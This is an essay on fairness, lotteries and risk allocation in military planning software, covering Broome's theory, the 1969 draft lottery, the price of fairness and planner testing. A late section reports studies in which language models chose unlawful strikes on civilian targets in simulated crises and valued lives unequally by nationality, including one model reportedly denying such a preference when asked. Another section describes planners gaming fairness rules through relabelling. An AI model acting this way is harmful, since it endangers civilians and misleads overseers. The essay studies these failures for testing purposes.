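In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from three assumptions, which Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, summarises. Each person's choices obey the axioms of expected utility. Social welfare rises with each person's expected utility. And social choices obey the axioms of expected utility too. If *V* is the social value of a plan, the third assumption implies that

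$$V(\text{toss})=\tfrac12V(\text{Plan 1})+\tfrac12V(\text{Plan 2})$$

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the view that tossing a coin between two equally good plans is exactly as good as choosing either one. If two people have the same claim to something that only one can have, he thought it better to give both "a fair shake" than to hand it to one.

A common reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "North leads after a fair draw" and "North leads because the general dislikes it" are different outcomes, and expected utility theory allows the first to be valued more highly. But if the simulator records only deaths, the planner will be indifferent between holding a draw and not holding one. The designers then have to either apply their fairness formula to the risks before the draw or penalize outcomes reached without a draw.

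### Broome's theory and its critics

John Broome has the best-known account of why a lottery is fair. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person, and his central principle is to treat equal claims equally. On this view, fairness depends only on how people are treated relative to one another. Piller illustrates this with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom the police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser allegedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten.

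Suppose that the soldiers in North and South have equal claims to be spared from leading the attack. Plans 4 and 5 are perfectly fair between the units because they treat them alike, even though Plan 5 kills 80 soldiers. A coin toss is only partly fair, because it gives the units the same chance but then treats them very differently. It is still fairer than choosing North outright. For Broome, fairness is one good among others, and a lottery is right when its benefits outweigh the fairness it gives up. Here, the toss leads to 12 fewer expected deaths than Plan 4. Broome thinks no algorithm can do this weighing in general. That is awkward for anyone building a planner, because choosing *k* settles the weighing for every case at once.

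Several critics deny that a chance of a good can stand in for the good itself. David Wasserman objects that nobody can eat chances, and Peter Stone and Tim Henning make similar objections. Piller replies that these objections work against a theory of Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, on which a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal shares of probability, but not against Broome. Broome needs only the weaker claim that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth anything in itself. The reply seems right about Broome, though it is unlikely to console a soldier whose unit is chosen.

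Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that lotteries contribute to fairness but thinks Broome gives them too much weight. He thinks the fairness of a draw should count only when the options are equally fair in outcome. If the outcome is the risk each unit actually has to run, Plan 4 is fairer than the toss, and the fairness of the draw can't compensate for that. But Lazenby ranks options only by fairness, so a planner that puts total deaths first could still accept his ranking. Plans 1 and 2 result in the same number of deaths and are equally unfair in outcome, so the choice between them is left to the draw.

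### When claims differ

Claims are seldom exactly equal. One unit may have fought yesterday, or one may be better at the job. Broome holds that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, and that even weaker claims should receive some satisfaction. He suggests a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim has a better chance of being satisfied.

Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, I need it to save my little finger, and your life matters a thousand times as much as my finger. A weighted lottery would give me about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and if I won, you would die. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to you without a lottery.

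Piller argues that Broome's theory can favor weighted lotteries when claims are close and still let a much stronger claim win outright. Suppose two colleagues finish a task early and one may go home. If their contributions justify odds of 51 to 49, denying the second colleague any chance is a large loss of fairness, while letting the slightly weaker claim win does little harm. At 90 to 10, denying the second colleague a chance is a small loss of fairness, while a lottery risks the greater harm of sending home the person who did a ninth as much work.

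James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. This problem is serious when comparing the loss of an arm with the loss of a finger, but less so when the claims rest on danger already faced, because a planner can calculate the odds. Suppose an earlier operation exposed North's soldiers to a 10 per cent risk and South's to 2 per cent. If North leads today with a probability of about 37 per cent, every soldier's total risk over the two operations is 21.2 per cent.

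Differences in skill are harder to handle, since being good at an attack doesn't obviously weaken a soldier's claim to be spared from it. If South would lose 32 soldiers when leading and North would lose 30, an even toss results in one more expected death than always sending North. The prioritarian sum offers a compromise. With *k* at 3, the best odds are 56 per cent for North and 44 for South, with 0.9 more expected deaths than always sending North.

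### What a lottery owes the losers

Someone who loses a draw has a good reason to accept the result if the odds were even and he could easily have won. A coin toss meets this standard, because a slightly different flick would have sent the other unit on the mission.

Other ways of breaking a tie can appear to give each unit an equal chance of safety without actually doing so. Suppose the planner sends the unit with the lower registration number, and nobody has looked up the numbers yet. As far as anyone knows, each unit has a 50 per cent chance of leading. But if the army gave North the lower number decades ago, safety was never "on the cards" for its soldiers, to use Broome's phrase, and they will lose every later tie as well. A planner that takes the first plan in its list has the same defect, and so does one whose random-number generator always starts from the same seed.

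Some philosophers think it makes no moral difference whether chance picks the victims or they are already determined but unknown. Johann Frick compares a vaccine that kills 1,000 children in a million at random with one that kills 1,000 who have a genetic weakness that nobody has time to test for. He considers the two morally alike, because a person who suffers a harm is typically no better off for having had a real chance of escaping it. Michael Otsuka gives real chances a little weight. Army planners can avoid the dispute by holding a real draw, which takes almost no effort.

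### Why a constrained planner may need chance

A fairness constraint can make random choice mathematically necessary. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one optimal policy involves no randomness, because the expected reward of a mixture of policies is an average of their expected rewards and can't exceed the best of them. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) prove in *Fairness with Dynamics* that when two groups must do equally well on average, the best fair policy may have to be random, and that in some problems no fair policy exists.

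The five-plan case illustrates both results. Suppose only Plans 1 and 2 are available and the two units must face equal risk. Either plan on its own breaks this constraint, and only a fair coin toss between them meets it. If Plan 2 becomes impossible, no policy meets the constraint.

Wen and colleagues also identify a case in which a fair policy always exists. If what happens to people depends only on the action, not the situation, the software can use the same odds in every situation. A loan offer may be like this, but an order to advance is not, because it can be safe on one road and deadly on another. Their approach uses the same kind of linear programme as for casualty caps. They tested it on a simulated bank whose refusals could damage applicants' ability to repay later loans. Software that ignored this effect learned unfair policies, while software that prepared for the worst possible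 effect was fair but performed poorly.

Random policies can also help when no constraint requires them. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) ask when such policies give a decision maker better combinations of performance and fairness. They assume that everyone's results are averages over the possible decisions and outcomes, so mixing two policies gives a result on the straight line between the results of each. Random policies then help exactly when the best non-random policies, plotted by performance and fairness, leave a gap or dent that such a line would cut across.

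In the five-plan case, a planner that doesn't use chance leaves somebody at a 30 per cent risk if it accepts no more than 36 expected deaths. It can lower the highest risk to 18 per cent only by accepting six more. Tossing a coin lowers the highest risk, measured before the toss, to 16 per cent without adding any expected deaths.

Whether random policies help depends on how fairness is defined. Gupta and colleagues prove that if fairness means small gaps between groups, random policies help when the decision maker has much more at stake in one kind of result than in another. A lender, for example, might earn far more from a repaid loan than it would lose on a default. If fairness means doing the best for the worst-off group, the decision maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

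Their experiments used two artificial datasets, on credit and hiring, and three real ones, on German loans, consumer loans from the lender Home Credit, and hospital patients with sepsis. They scored each type of policy from 0 to 1 on the range of good compromises it offered. The table shows the scores on test data when the same rule applied to every group and fairness meant small gaps.

| Dataset | Without chance | With chance |
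|---|---|---|
| Artificial credit | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Artificial hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| German loans | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Home Credit consumer loans | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 |

When fairness meant helping the worst-off group, no score changed by more than 0.02. In the five-plan case, however, the toss helps the worst-off soldiers a great deal, probably because the unit endangered by Plan 1 is safe under Plan 2, and vice versa.

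These results concern one-off decisions about large numbers of people. A lender that randomises over thousands of applicants can expect luck to even out within each group. But in a single battle, one coin toss decides for 200 soldiers together, so the risk is shared fairly only on average, just as a cap can be met only in expectation.

If there will be many attacks, taking turns divides the risk more reliably than tossing a coin each time. Over ten tosses, there is an 11 per cent chance that one unit will lead at least eight attacks. Tossing once to decide who goes first, then alternating, avoids this. It also answers the objection that the war may end early, since both units had the same chance of going first.

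### Rapoport's bomber crews

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport told a story about a bomber base in the Pacific in the Second World War. Fliers there had a 25 per cent chance of surviving their quota of missions. Someone worked out that planes carrying twice as many bombs could do the job in half as many flights, but would have no room for the fuel to come back. If the fliers drew lots, half would fly one way to certain death and the other half would not fly, so each flier's chance of survival would double to 50 per cent. In the story, nobody adopted the plan. Rapoport believed the story but could not verify it.

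The arithmetic gives reason to doubt Rapoport's figures. One flight to certain death replaces two ordinary flights, so the exchange saves lives only if a flier dies on more than half of ordinary flights. If the quota was 30 missions, a 25 per cent chance of surviving all 30 means a risk of death of about 4.5 per cent per flight, or about 9 per cent over two flights. Rapoport's figures fit only if the quota was a single mission.

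The story is still a good test of ex ante fairness, because an ex ante planner would approve the lottery. It lowers everyone's risk of death from 75 per cent to 50, and the formula treats an even chance of being sent to certain death like any other 50 per cent risk. Most people would probably refuse. A flier on an ordinary mission can keep hoping to survive, but one who has lost the draw must take off knowing he will die, so he has a strong reason to break the agreement. Designers who don't want a planner to order anyone to certain death need a separate limit on the risk a person may face after the draw. A limit of 30 per cent would allow the toss between Plans 1 and 2.

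### The draft lottery of December 1969

The United States has used lotteries to decide who must go to war. Until 1969, local boards had wide discretion over which young men to draft for Vietnam. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) reports that high-school graduates, poor men and black men were more likely to have to serve. President Nixon replaced this discretion with a lottery. On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, from a glass bowl on live television. The first contained 14 September, so men born on that date would be called first. The armed forces eventually called men born on the first 195 dates drawn, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

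If the capsules had been in random order, the average number for each month would have been close to 183.5, but every month from January to June averaged higher and every month from July to December averaged lower. March had the highest average, 225.8, and December the lowest, 121.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that 15 of the first 100 dates drawn were in December and six in January, along with an estimate that chance would split the months like this about once in 500 draws. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, calculates a correlation of −0.226 between a man's birthday and his draft number. Men born in the second half of the year got 109 of the 183 lowest numbers, and those born in the first half got 74.

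The statistician Stephen Fienberg traced the fault to the mixing in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971), relying on a newspaper account that the officer in charge confirmed as basically correct. Two officials filled the capsules month by month. They put each new month into one side of a wooden box and pushed it into the earlier months with a cardboard divider, so they mixed the January capsules 11 times and the December ones only once. One of them shook the box, carried it up three flights of stairs, and brought it back down before the draw. The capsules then went into the bowl without any stirring, and the people drawing them mostly took them from the top.

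Officials had made a similar mistake in 1940. They emptied 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too short to reach the bottom. None of the first 2,400 capsules drawn had a number between 300 and 600. Fienberg concludes that thorough physical mixing is extremely difficult.

For the next draw, in July 1970, the government took advice from the statistician John Tukey. The National Bureau of Standards supplied random tables that set the order in which dates went into one rotating drum and numbers into another. Officials had tested the drums with black and white capsules, and turned them for an hour before drawing from both. Starr finds no sign of bias this time. Tukey had stressed that nobody can judge a draw by a single result, because even a fair one may look odd, so people have to know how it works.

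### What a military lottery has to settle

The pool has to be settled first, because a fair draw can't correct an unfair pool. The 1969 draft lottery covered men aged 19 to 25 and left out volunteers, and President Johnson had earlier called for equal treatment of "all men in like circumstances". Suppose three units could lead an attack, but one has a well-connected commander who keeps it out of the draw. Each of the other two then has a one in two chance of having to lead, when it should be one in three.

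A draw for a dangerous task should include only units with the skills to do it, so a unit that can't cross a river should be left out of the draw for a river crossing. Skill requirements also make it tempting to define a task so narrowly that only one unit ever qualifies. An army that wants to share danger may have to train more units for dangerous tasks, long before the planner runs.

The planner also has to choose between drawing whole units and drawing individuals. Picking 100 names from both units would spread the losses, but it would send people into battle beside strangers. Suppose this raised the risk of leading from 30 per cent to 36. Each soldier's risk before the draw would then rise from 16 per cent to 19, and six more soldiers would be expected to die. A coin toss between units already gives every soldier the same chance, so drawing individuals would need some other advantage,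 such as sparing one home town the loss of 30 people at once.

The army can't televise the draw, because that would tell the enemy who was coming, but it could keep a sealed record and let soldiers' representatives inspect it after the operation. The record should list the plans, the odds and the method before the draw, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Random choices can also make the army harder to predict, but the odds that best deceive an enemy may not be the fair ones, so the record should show whether the planner set them for fairness or deception.

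Proving that the draw was honest is easier than it was in 1969, but a computer's random number won't convince soldiers who distrust whoever runs the computer. Tukey's remedy was to have two people each toss a coin and let the result depend on whether the coins match. The result is fair if either coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. Similarly, each unit and the headquarters could submit a sealed number, and the planner could choose Plan 1 if the sum is even and Plan 2 if it is odd. No one can fix the result as long as at least one of them picks odd or even at random and nobody sees another's number before submitting their own.

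If a commander can demand one new toss whenever North loses, North's chance of leading falls from a half to a quarter. A planner might also repeat the draw, even without any favouritism. Suppose *k* is 3 and the coin has landed on Plan 1, which scores 63.2. If the planner then recalculates, it finds that a new toss would improve the score to 51.5, so it tosses again, and by the same reasoning would never stop. To prevent this, it must record that the draw took place and treat the result as binding.

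A redraw may be justified if the pool changes. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case from Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard and draw lots for the only buoy. B wins, but before anyone throws it, C and D fall in too. An equal draw between B, C and D would give A and B an overall chance of one in six each, and C and D one in three, just because they fell in later. Vong would hold a new draw among all four. Broome objects that this ignores B's win. Le Blevennec agrees with Broome on this point and defends a weighted redraw that gives B a 50 per cent chance and C and D 25 per cent each. This takes B's win into account and gives everyone an overall chance of one in four.

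The same odds work for a dangerous task. Suppose North has lost a toss with South and must lead an attack, but two more units arrive before it begins. South should stay out of the second draw, which should give North a 50 per cent chance of leading and each new unit 25 per cent. Measured from before the toss, all four units then have a one-in-four chance of leading.

Finally, civilians, unlike volunteer soldiers, never agreed to take part. Many of the men in the 1969 pool hadn't agreed either, but their own government could at least argue that they owed it service and that somebody had to go. The residents of a foreign town owe the attacking army nothing. Adding Plan 4 to the lottery, which follows from the prioritarian sum once *k* exceeds 12.5, would give them a chance of facing a 5 per cent risk so that soldiers could be a little safer. Their claim to be spared is much stronger than the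 soldiers', and on Piller's reading of Broome, a much stronger claim should be met without a draw.

A lottery among civilians has a narrower use. An army that must advance past one of two villages may find that the expected harm is the same on both roads, after doing everything feasible to reduce the danger on each. A coin toss is then fairer than always taking the road past the poorer village. But the villagers can't inspect the draw or refuse to enter it, and if one road is safer for civilians, the duty to minimise harm to them requires the army to take that road.

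## Measuring what fairness costs and testing the planner

An army that builds a fairness rule into a planner should know how many extra deaths the rule is likely to cause. The usual measure is the price of fairness, which is the extra expected deaths under the chosen plan as a share of the lowest total that any available plan achieves:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{D_{\text{chosen}}-D_{\text{lowest}}}{D_{\text{lowest}}}$$

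In the five-plan case, the lowest total is 36. The last two columns compare each choice with Plan 1.

| Choice | Expected deaths | Price of fairness | Soldiers' deaths | Town's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between Plans 1 and 2 | 36 | 0% | no change | no change |
| Plan 3 | 42 | 17% | +2 | +4 |
| Plan 4 | 48 | 33% | −4 | +16 |
| Plan 5 | 83 | 131% | +48 | −1 |

The percentage doesn't show which group the extra deaths fall on. A commander who sees only "33 per cent" for Plan 4 can't tell that all of those deaths are among the residents, so the planner should list the change in deaths for each group beside the percentage.

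The percentage of extra deaths expected under Plan 3, compared with the plan that has the lowest total, also depends on which plans the software has found. If a longer search turned up a plan with 30 expected deaths, the figure for Plan 3 would rise from 17 to 40 per cent. If the search had missed Plans 1 and 2, Plan 3 would have the lowest total and its figure would be zero. A low figure may only mean that the software considered too few alternatives.

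### How high the price can go

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced the measure for problems in which a central decision maker divides resources among several parties. They define it in terms of benefits, as the share of the highest achievable total that a fair division gives up. Suppose that each of *n* parties could get the same maximum benefit, and that the decision maker can mix any two divisions. The price is then at most

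$$\text{proportional fairness: }1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{maximin: }1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

Proportional fairness is the alpha-fairness objective with α = 1.

| Parties | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

*Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) studies the same two rules and tightens the original bounds.

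Suppose an army has one medical convoy for three villages. Two lie on the same road, so a single trip serves both, and the third lies in the opposite direction. If every trip goes to the pair, those two villages get everything they need and the third gets nothing. Maximin splits the trips evenly, so each village gets half of what it needs. The total need met falls from two villages' worth to 1.5, a loss of 25 per cent, which is the largest loss possible under maximin with three parties. Proportional fairness sends two-thirds of the trips to the pair and loses 17 per cent.

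The loss from fairness is therefore large when helping the worst-off party uses up resources that could have helped many others at once. It tends to be small when the planner can shift burdens in small amounts, as in Zhang and Shah's simulated factory, where maximin led to a loss of 3.3 per cent.

The bounds give little guidance about deaths. If a person's benefit is their chance of survival, moving from Plan 1 to Plan 4 lowers the expected number of survivors from 564 to 552, a price of fairness of 2.1 per cent. The maximin bound on that price for 600 parties is 99.3 per cent. The same move raises expected deaths by 33 per cent, from 36 to 48, and no general bound applies to that increase. Suppose one plan exposes a single scout to a 20 per cent risk and everyone else to none, while another exposes all 600 people to a 19 per cent risk. Under maximin, the planner chooses the second plan,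 and expected deaths rise from 0.2 to 114. Anyone who quotes a price of fairness in war should say whether it is a share of survivors or of deaths, because the price of almost any rule looks small as a share of survivors.

Designers can also set a limit on the price of fairness first, then choose a rule that stays within it. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) treats the choice of objective as a choice between efficiency and fairness. In the five-plan case, an army that would accept a price of at most 20 per cent can rule out a priority weight *k* above 5.77, because the planner would then pick Plan 4, which exceeds that limit.

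### Planners that already spread risk

Trucks that carry dangerous chemicals raise a similar problem in peacetime, because the route with the lowest total risk may take every truck past the same homes. In *Modeling Equity of Risk in the Transportation of Hazardous Materials* (1990), Gopalan, Kolluri, Batta and Karwan divided a region into zones and looked for the set of routes with the lowest total risk, while limiting how much the risk could differ between any two zones. On the road network of Albany, New York, they found that varying the routes made the risk much more equal with a modest increase in the total.

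Repeated trips probably help to limit how much fairness adds to total risk. Suppose a trip through zone A carries 1 unit of risk and a trip through zone B carries 1.2. Sending ten trucks through A gives A 10 units and B none. Sending five through each zone gives A 5 units and B 6, so the total rises from 10 to 11, an increase of only 10 per cent.

Driverless cars have to divide risk within seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates each road user's risk on every path the car could take, by combining the probability of a collision with the harm it would do. The planner then combines five principles: low total risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger, and a maximum acceptable risk. Each has a counterpart among the rules for the five-plan case,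 from the aggregate rule to the cap. The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The principles can still conflict, so the result depends on their relative weights.

*Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* (Pozanco and Borrajo, 2022) studies software that plans for several robots or workers with a shared list of goals. In one example, three robots have eight jobs in a warehouse, and the plan that uses the least energy gives all eight to one robot. Pozanco and Borrajo tried maximin, which maximises the number of goals achieved by the robot that achieves the fewest, and a rule that minimises the gap between the busiest and least busy robots. They also applied both rules to workload.

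Two ways of building these rules into a planner were tested on 180 problems from nine domains. The first assigns goals fairly and then plans. Its plans cost about 1.2 times as much as those of a standard planner, which used only one or two robots in most problems, but its fairness scores were about 2.2 times as good. The second counts each robot's goals during planning and adds a large penalty for an unfair division. It had the best scores for sharing goals on the 110 problems that every method solved, but it solved only 141 or 142 of the 180, compared with 170 to 174 for the first method.

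Assigning shares in advance can make planning impossible. Three of the warehouse jobs need a hammer, and there are only two hammers, so no plan exists if each robot gets one of those jobs. An army could make the same mistake by giving three units an equal share of river crossings before checking how many of the units have boats.

### What changes when an enemy reacts

In war, an enemy who learns the planner's fairness rule can exploit it. This problem doesn't arise in routing chemical trucks, because treating the people who live along a road fairly doesn't make a spill there more likely.

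Suppose the enemy has a reserve that can prepare for one plan and would add ten expected deaths if the army used that plan. If the planner always picks Plan 1, the reserve always prepares for it, and the total is 46 expected deaths. If the planner tosses a coin between Plans 1 and 2, the reserve prepares for the wrong one half the time, and the total is 41, the lowest the army can achieve. If the planner always picks Plan 3, the total is 52. That is 27 per cent above the lowest achievable total, up from 17 per cent without the reserve, because the enemy can always prepare for a fixed choice.

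An enemy can also exploit casualty caps by putting civilians in danger. Only Plan 3 meets the earlier caps of 20, 20 and 10. If the enemy moves its guns closer to the town, so that Plan 3 is expected to kill 11 residents, the planner has no permitted plan left. Dropping the cap would be a poor response because the residents still have a claim to protection. But the army should use a wargame to measure how often an opponent who knows the caps can block every plan.

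An estimate of how many extra deaths a fairness rule causes can be badly wrong if it assumes a passive enemy. Testers should therefore let the simulated enemy adapt to each rule before they compare the deaths.

### Varying the weights and forecasts

A sensitivity test changes the inputs a little at a time and records when the chosen plan changes. The next table does this for the prioritarian sum. The priority weight *k* varies across the columns. Each row multiplies the forecast of deaths in the town by the same factor under every plan and leaves the forecasts for soldiers fixed. The planner has to pick one plan outright.

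| Deaths in the town | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original forecast | Plan 4 | Plan 4 | Plan 4 |
| As forecast | Plans 1 and 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
| Twice the forecast | Plans 1 and 2 | Plans 1 and 2 | Plan 3 |
| Four times the forecast | Plans 1 and 2 | Plans 1 and 2 | Plans 1 and 2 |

When the forecast is off by a factor of two in one direction or four in the other, the weight doesn't affect which plan the planner picks. With *k* at 3, it picks Plan 3 only if the town's deaths are between 0.83 and 1.68 times the original forecast. The errors at Hawija and Tokhar were far larger than that. An army with forecasts this poor would gain more from finding out who lives in the town than from debating whether *k* should be 3 or 4.

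The test also shows where a tiny change reverses the decision, as it does under the aggregate rule when Plans 1 and 2 are almost tied. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a rule that forbids such jumps. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of choosing an action for a person in situation *x*, the rule requires

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

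People in similar situations must then have similar chances, and *L* limits how fast those chances may change as their situations differ. The researchers prove that the best policy under this rule must randomise near the point where the two actions are equally good, and they calculate how much performance is lost by following the rule.

For two plans whose expected deaths differ by *d*, a planner could choose the safer one with probability 1/2 + *d*/4, rising to certainty when *d* reaches 2. The extra expected deaths are the difference multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse plan:

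$$d\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac d4\right)\le\tfrac14$$

With forecasts of 35.9 and 36, the planner picks Plan 1 with a probability of 52.5 per cent. Gradual switching never adds more than a quarter of an expected death here, a very small increase in exchange for not sending the same unit every time because of a rounding error. Such a rule is harder to learn by trial and error. Xue and colleagues show that when four or more features describe each situation, most of the loss during learning comes from working out how the odds should change near the switching point.

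### Comparing forecasts with deaths, group by group

After each operation, the army can compare the forecast with what happened, but one operation proves little. If the forecast for the town is 4 deaths and deaths follow a Poisson distribution, 8 or more people will die about 5 per cent of the time even when the forecast is right. If ten such operations kill 80 residents against a forecast of 40, the chance of that many deaths under a correct forecast is less than one in a million. The army needs more operations than this calculation implies, because one shell can kill a family and real deaths therefore cluster.

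Testers have to compare forecast and actual deaths separately for each group. Suppose that over a campaign the planner forecast 200 deaths among soldiers and 40 among residents, and the true figures were 180 and 60. Testers who checked only the total would find no error, since both totals are 240, even though the planner underestimated deaths among residents by a third and overestimated deaths among soldiers.

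The army can also count deaths only under the plan it chose. If the planner wrongly rates a road as dangerous, the army avoids that road and never discovers the mistake. Lotteries help a little. When the army flips a coin to choose between Plans 1 and 2 in many similar operations, it gets unbiased evidence about both forecasts, because the planner's errors didn't influence the choice.

### Plans that meet the rule only on paper

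Software sometimes meets a fairness rule in a way that helps nobody. Pozanco and Borrajo warn that a planner could meet their workload rules by making idle robots move in circles. One of their comparison planners did something similar, even though it had no fairness rule. It scored best on the workload of the least busy robot because it made robots carry out unnecessary actions, and it scored worst on cost.

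In war, levelling down of this kind kills people. Starting from Plan 1, a planner told to equalise the two units' risks could send South on a pointless patrol. That would raise the risk to South's soldiers to 30 per cent, and 28 more soldiers would be expected to die.

Changing people's labels is another way to pass. Suppose the planner with caps of 20, 20 and 10 has picked Plan 3. An officer then reclassifies 220 of the town's 400 residents as suspected fighters, and the software stops counting their deaths. Plan 4's recorded toll in the town falls from 20 to 9, which is within the cap. Its recorded total falls to 37, just below Plan 3's 37.6, so the planner switches to Plan 4. Twelve more town residents are now expected to die than under Plan 3, but the recorded tolls are within every cap.

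Harm can also fall outside the period that the planner measures. For example, a variant of Plan 3 might cut off the town's water, with three residents expected to die in the fighting and 30 to die of disease over the next two months. If the planner stops counting when the fighting ends, the variant has 37 expected deaths and looks better than Plan 3, which has 42. If the planner also counts the next two months, the variant has 67.

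Testers can look for all of this by running the planner again with one definition changed. They can restore the labels people had before planning began, count everyone the planner left out, or extend the period by two months. If the chosen plan looks much worse under the new definition, someone should examine how it passed under the old one. Testers should also compare the chosen plan with the one the planner would pick without the rule. This shows whether the rule has put some people in more danger without making anyone safer, as in the patrol example.

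### How language models spread harm without a rule

A language model that drafts plans will distribute risk in some way even if nobody has told it how. Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulated crisis, one model ran six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to strikes on hospitals. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

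Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Dual-use targets serve both civilians and the military. The last two columns give the average figure per strike on either kind of target.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
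|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about a sixth | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose unlawful targets, and the harm per strike rose as the crisis went on, so a test that stops after one answer would miss this increase. The region made little difference to civilian strikes but did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model and region, the study could easily have missed other differences.

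Drinkall acknowledges that the setting may have encouraged violence, since half of the 30 available actions were strikes. The study also didn't compare the models with human officers. The models are well behind those of late 2026, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to what current systems would do.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for a model's values more directly. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, made them choose one of each pair, and fitted a score to the choices. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for the value of saving *N* people from country *X*:

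$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal scores. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. According to the paper, the same model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly. The curve would be a strange objective for a planner, because it makes saving 20 people instead of 10 worth no more than saving two instead of one.

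The main criticism is that the forced choice produced the ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries with a five-point scale that included "no preference". The model chose that option in every comparison. When the researchers removed it, leaving four points, the unequal values reappeared. They conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

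This is good evidence that the ten-to-one figure isn't a fixed belief. It is less reassuring about planning, because a planner has to return a plan and often can't answer "no preference". Indifference would be harmless if the software then chose at random with equal odds, but a model forced to choose may tend to favor the same option each time.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but put the same choices inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rankings within the human lives category were among the least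 stable.

Shifts of that size could change which plan a planner recommends. In the five-plan case with *k* at 3, giving each resident's term a weight above 1.77 moves the choice from Plan 3 back to Plans 1 and 2. A model whose weight for residents rose from 1 to 2.47 between two styles of briefing would therefore recommend different plans for the same battle. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test a military briefing, so their results can't tell us a planner's exchange rates.

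Other studies find that group labels affect choices. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites work by Hatemo and colleagues in which nationality influenced trolley-style decisions by Llama, Mistral and Qwen models more than gender or age did. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models decided for or against people of different groups in moral dilemmas. On balance, DeepSeek-V3.2 decided against Hispanic people by 15.8 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so by 4.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also decided in favour of Muslims by 7.3 points. The underlying rates have margins of error of roughly two to five points, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

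An army can run a similar test on its own planner by giving it the same briefing twice with the labels changed. Testers might exchange the names of North and South, or move the town to another country, while leaving every military fact the same. Suppose exchanging the names changes which unit's position gets the dangerous task in 12 of 100 briefings. If six changes favour each name, the model is probably just inconsistent. Chance would make all 12 favour the same name only about once in 2,000 tests. The briefings should have the format that staff use in operations, and testers should repeat the swap whenever that format changes or someone steers the model towards different values.

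## Deciding who sets the weights, caps and rankings

An army can test whether a planner follows its fairness rule, but it can't get the numbers in the rule from a test or forecast. In the five-plan case, raising the priority weight *k* from 1 to 8 changes the choice from Plans 1 and 2 to Plan 4, which raises each resident's risk from 1 per cent to 5. Caps, slacks and rankings can shift danger just as much. Somebody has to choose all of these, and many of the people whose lives depend on the choice will have no part in it.

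### Who could choose the numbers

Commanders are the obvious candidates because they know what the mission needs, can adjust the numbers as it changes, and answer for the result. But they are also responsible for their own soldiers, so they are hardly neutral between a soldier's risk and a resident's. They will also disagree with each other, so if each commander set *k*, the residents' risk could rise fivefold because a different officer had come on duty.

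A legislature could set one number for the whole force, and voters could hold the legislature to account. The need for secrecy makes this difficult, because an enemy who knows a cap can arrange its guns so that every plan exceeds it. The legislature might publish a principle, such as that a resident's risk counts at least as much as a soldier's, and leave the exact caps to a closed committee. Voters still couldn't judge caps they had never seen, and the residents of a foreign town have no vote.

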